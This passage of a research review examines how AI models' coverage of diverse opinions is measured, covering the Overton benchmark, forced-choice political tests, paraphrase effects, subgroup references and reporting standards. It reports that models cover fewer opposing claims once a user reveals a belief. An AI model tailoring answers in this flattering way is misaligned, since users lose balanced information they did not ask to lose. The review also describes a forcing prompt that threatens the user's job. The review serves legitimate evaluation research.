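The score gives every viewpoint equal weight, however few people hold it. On gun control, the algorithm found six viewpoints. The reply from OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, for a score of 0.33, although 66% of participants held those two views. The other seven models covered none. On universal basic income, three models earned a sixth of the available score by covering a viewpoint held by one participant out of about 60 (1.7%). Weighting the score by group size avoids this problem, but omitting a minority's viewpoint then lowers the score only slightly. The average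 weighted score was 0.48, because models tend to cover the more popular views.

Rankings also depended on the questions. On the 15 political questions, o4-mini scored highest and DeepSeek V3 had the lowest unweighted score. On the 45 questions about values and everyday life, DeepSeek V3 scored highest and o4-mini had the lowest weighted score. In an earlier pilot with 100 people and 30 questions, o4-mini ranked first overall. A sampling method that does well on one set of questions may therefore not do well on another.

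Because human ratings are expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them for the political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, but each test replaced only one model's ratings with predictions and kept the human ratings for the other seven. When all eight models are ranked by the predicted scores in the preprint, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26, mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks seventh on the human scores but first on the predicted ones. The predictions also require each participant's ratings of other replies to the same question, so they cannot replace a survey for a new question.

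The benchmark rates one reply per model. To test a sampling method with it, a developer could count the viewpoints that a whole set of replies covers, as in the pooled score. Sets with more text have more chances to cover a viewpoint. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which uses the same kind of score for compromise statements between political factions, warns that longer texts could inflate it. The developer should therefore compare sets with the same number of replies and roughly the same number of words.

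### Forced choices, order and paraphrase

Multiple-choice answers take less work to evaluate than open-ended replies, but the format can lead a model to take a stance it would not otherwise take. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed this with the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements come with four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. Ten of 12 earlier studies that gave language models the test used prompts meant to make the model choose.

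Without such a prompt, five of the ten models never or almost never picked an option, and even the most compliant model didn't pick one for about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 of these failures, 63 replies argued for both sides and only 6 refused to answer. Forcing a choice turns a balanced reply into a vote for one side. The results also depended on how the prompt forced a choice. When it added that the user would otherwise lose their job, the Llama 2 models largely stopped giving valid answers, while both versions of GPT-4 resisted every kind of forcing prompt.

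Small changes in wording also changed the results. Across ten paraphrases of the opening question, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements. It agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Its overall position shifted by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test.

These models are several generations old. The test still has some use despite their results, since GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the two models in the paraphrase experiment, stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant throughout. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends forced choice as a consistent basis for comparing many models, and cites evidence that their leanings point in the same direction on different tests. That may be enough to compare the direction of their leanings, but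 distributional pluralism also requires the size of each answer's share, and the paraphrase results make those shares hard to trust.

The order of the options also complicates the evaluation. Mazeika and colleagues found that models sometimes favour one letter whichever option it stands for. Averaging over both orders turns this bias into a 50/50 split. That is only 0.10 from the population's 60/40 split, but with the options in a fixed order, a user would get the same answer every time.

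Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined three assumptions behind survey tests of cultural values. The first is that a model's answer does not depend on how the test presents the question. The second is that a model that agrees with a culture on one issue, such as caring for parents, also agrees with it on others. The third is that a prompt can reliably make the model answer from that culture's perspective. Their results led them to call for systematic robustness checks.

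One check is to average answers over paraphrases of each question, as *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) does with the World Values Survey. Johnson also found that LaMDA, an early Google model, answered questions about family differently depending on whether they used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". Averaging gives a steadier estimate, but the spread between paraphrases should also be reported. Many sampling methods change the prompt, so a change in stances could come from the new wording rather than the method. For a fair comparison, ordinary sampling should use the same number of paraphrases.

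Having one model answer freely and another classify its stance introduces its own format effect. According to *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), models that wrote balanced answers to contested questions took definite sides when they acted as judges, for instance in favour of vegetarianism. The judge in the five-country study also made enough mistakes to matter. Human raters are a better check but still imperfect, since those who rated persona answers agreed only weakly with each other.

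### A country, a group or a person

A model can match a population overall without matching any group in it. Suppose half of the population is under 50, and 80% of that half would advise the woman to go, but only 40% of the older half would, so 60% of the whole population would. A model that predicts 40% for the younger half and 80% for the older half matches the population exactly but is wrong by 40 percentage points about each group. Wu and Bodhwani use a similar example to argue that every claim of pluralism should name its human reference, which can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup.

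Smaller groups reveal more of these errors but need more data. If a survey of 1,000 people divides them by four age groups, two genders and five religions, each combination has 25 people on average. The standard error for a 60/40 split is about ten percentage points, so an apparent difference between groups may be noise. Finer divisions can also lead a model to exaggerate differences between groups that largely agree.

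*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave similar answers for different countries, near the middle of nearly every scale. Such a model appears well aligned with any country whose real values are average. The paper's evaluation therefore also accounts for how far a model's answers for a country differ from the model's global average.

Research on coverage has hardly dealt with countries or groups. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that met their criteria for naming both an aim and a human reference. Four of these tested Overton pluralism, and all four used a whole population. Wu and Bodhwani propose asking several groups which views each considers reasonable, since a view may be common in one group and unthinkable in another.

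Wu and Bodhwani treat individuals separately, because predicting what one user wants does not show that a system represents disagreement among many. Even for one person, a system could be judged against the values the person states or the answers they rate highly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares these two standards for 1,396 participants in PRISM, who first said how much seven qualities of a reply mattered to them and then rated 29,347 replies.

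The ratings depended at least as much on features the survey had not mentioned, such as length, formatting and refusal phrases, as on textual measures of the seven qualities. People who prioritized a quality tended to prefer models that others saw as strong in it, but they did not give higher ratings to individual replies that scored well on its textual measure. Personal information improved predictions of a person's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's choices together improved them by 1.11.

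Only one of the seven qualities concerned values, and participants rated it the least important, at 54 out of 100. After a conversation, they rated its importance as a reason for their choice at 67 on average. It was the only quality whose rating rose, perhaps because many conversations were about values or controversial topics, and because participants could mark a reason as not applicable.

Neither standard is clearly right. People may rate the reply in favour of going higher because it is longer, and the priority someone states may not predict which reply they prefer. Asking people directly about the job abroad is a safer way to find out how opinion divides on it.

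### Whether to mirror a population at all

All these comparisons assume that resembling people is desirable, which Zhang, Diddee and colleagues leave as an open question. When they asked for the best car to buy in 2023, eight people named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota in all five replies they print. Any one of those people would probably repeat their answer if asked again, so a consistent assistant behaves like one person. Consistency is valuable in medical or legal advice, but when a single assistant advises millions of people, it can impose one view on all of them.

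The argument for presenting all reasonable views is that users can then choose among them. This differs from the argument for neutrality, because a neutral reply may not represent anyone's views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that, among seven models, those with higher coverage tended to seem more politically slanted to other raters, with a correlation of −0.41. Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off, but the result is a reason not to use neutrality as a substitute for coverage. Covering every view also makes replies longer.

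Adapting to the user makes advice more relevant. Someone who writes that no salary could justify leaving a parent hardly needs a long argument for taking the job. But adapting also risks flattery. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, which checks replies against claims from real online discussions, found that models covered fewer of these claims once the user had revealed a belief. A user who mentions a leaning in passing may therefore see fewer opposing arguments without having asked for that.

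Some views may deserve exclusion even though people hold them. One political question in the Overton benchmark is about gay conversion therapy, and the algorithm found 13 viewpoints on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reply covered only two of them, for an unweighted score of 0.15, but those two accounted for 82% of participants. A developer might defend leaving out some of the other 11, and the low score doesn't show whether the omissions were deliberate. *POW* (2025), which tests which political positions models will voice, criticizes most models for seeming unable to articulate authoritarian-left or right-liberal views, and raises the concern that this narrows public debate.

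*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that existing measures of coverage do not show which topics are missing. A list of the missing views would help both sides of this dispute, because a developer could justify or correct each exclusion. If the case for staying is missing only because the sampler never drew it, nobody decided to exclude it.

Wu and Bodhwani distinguish describing what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs, which resolves much of the dispute. A simulated survey should aim to reproduce the 60/40 split, while an assistant advising a real woman should be able to present both options and take her circumstances into account.

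### What a fair test has to report

Suppose a developer compares four methods on the question about the job abroad. Separate draws split 92/8. A higher temperature gives 70% for going, 18% for staying and 12% for tossing a coin, which nobody in the population supports. A list prompt always produces two answers for each stance. A program draws each stance independently with the survey's probabilities. In the table, validity is the share of a method's stances that at least one person in the population supports.

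| Method | Validity | Sets of four with both stances | Distance from 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | 2 of 2 | 28% | 0.32 |
| Higher temperature | 2 of 3 | 54% | 0.22 |
| List prompt | 2 of 2 | 100% | 0.10 |
| Stances drawn from the survey | 2 of 2 | 84% | 0 |

The list prompt scores best on coverage and the survey program scores best on proportion, so a developer could make either method look best by reporting only one of these columns. The higher temperature scores better than separate draws on both measures, but worse on validity.

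The list prompt does no better on proportion than the uniform baseline, so its distance is not evidence that the model contains any information about public opinion. For coverage, the natural comparison is with a sample of the same number of people. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes this comparison in a study of book reviews. Four randomly chosen members of this population would include both stances 84% of the time. A sampling method that exceeds this figure may be useful for presenting options, but it does not behave like a random sample of people.

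Wu and Bodhwani would also require researchers to state each result's aim, whose opinions it uses and how they obtained the answers, and to give group sizes and uncertainty for any claim about a subgroup. Reports should also include results for individual questions, because an average can hide a missing stance. A method that covers both stances on nine questions and only one on the tenth has an average coverage of 95%, and the missing stance could be on the question about the ageing father.
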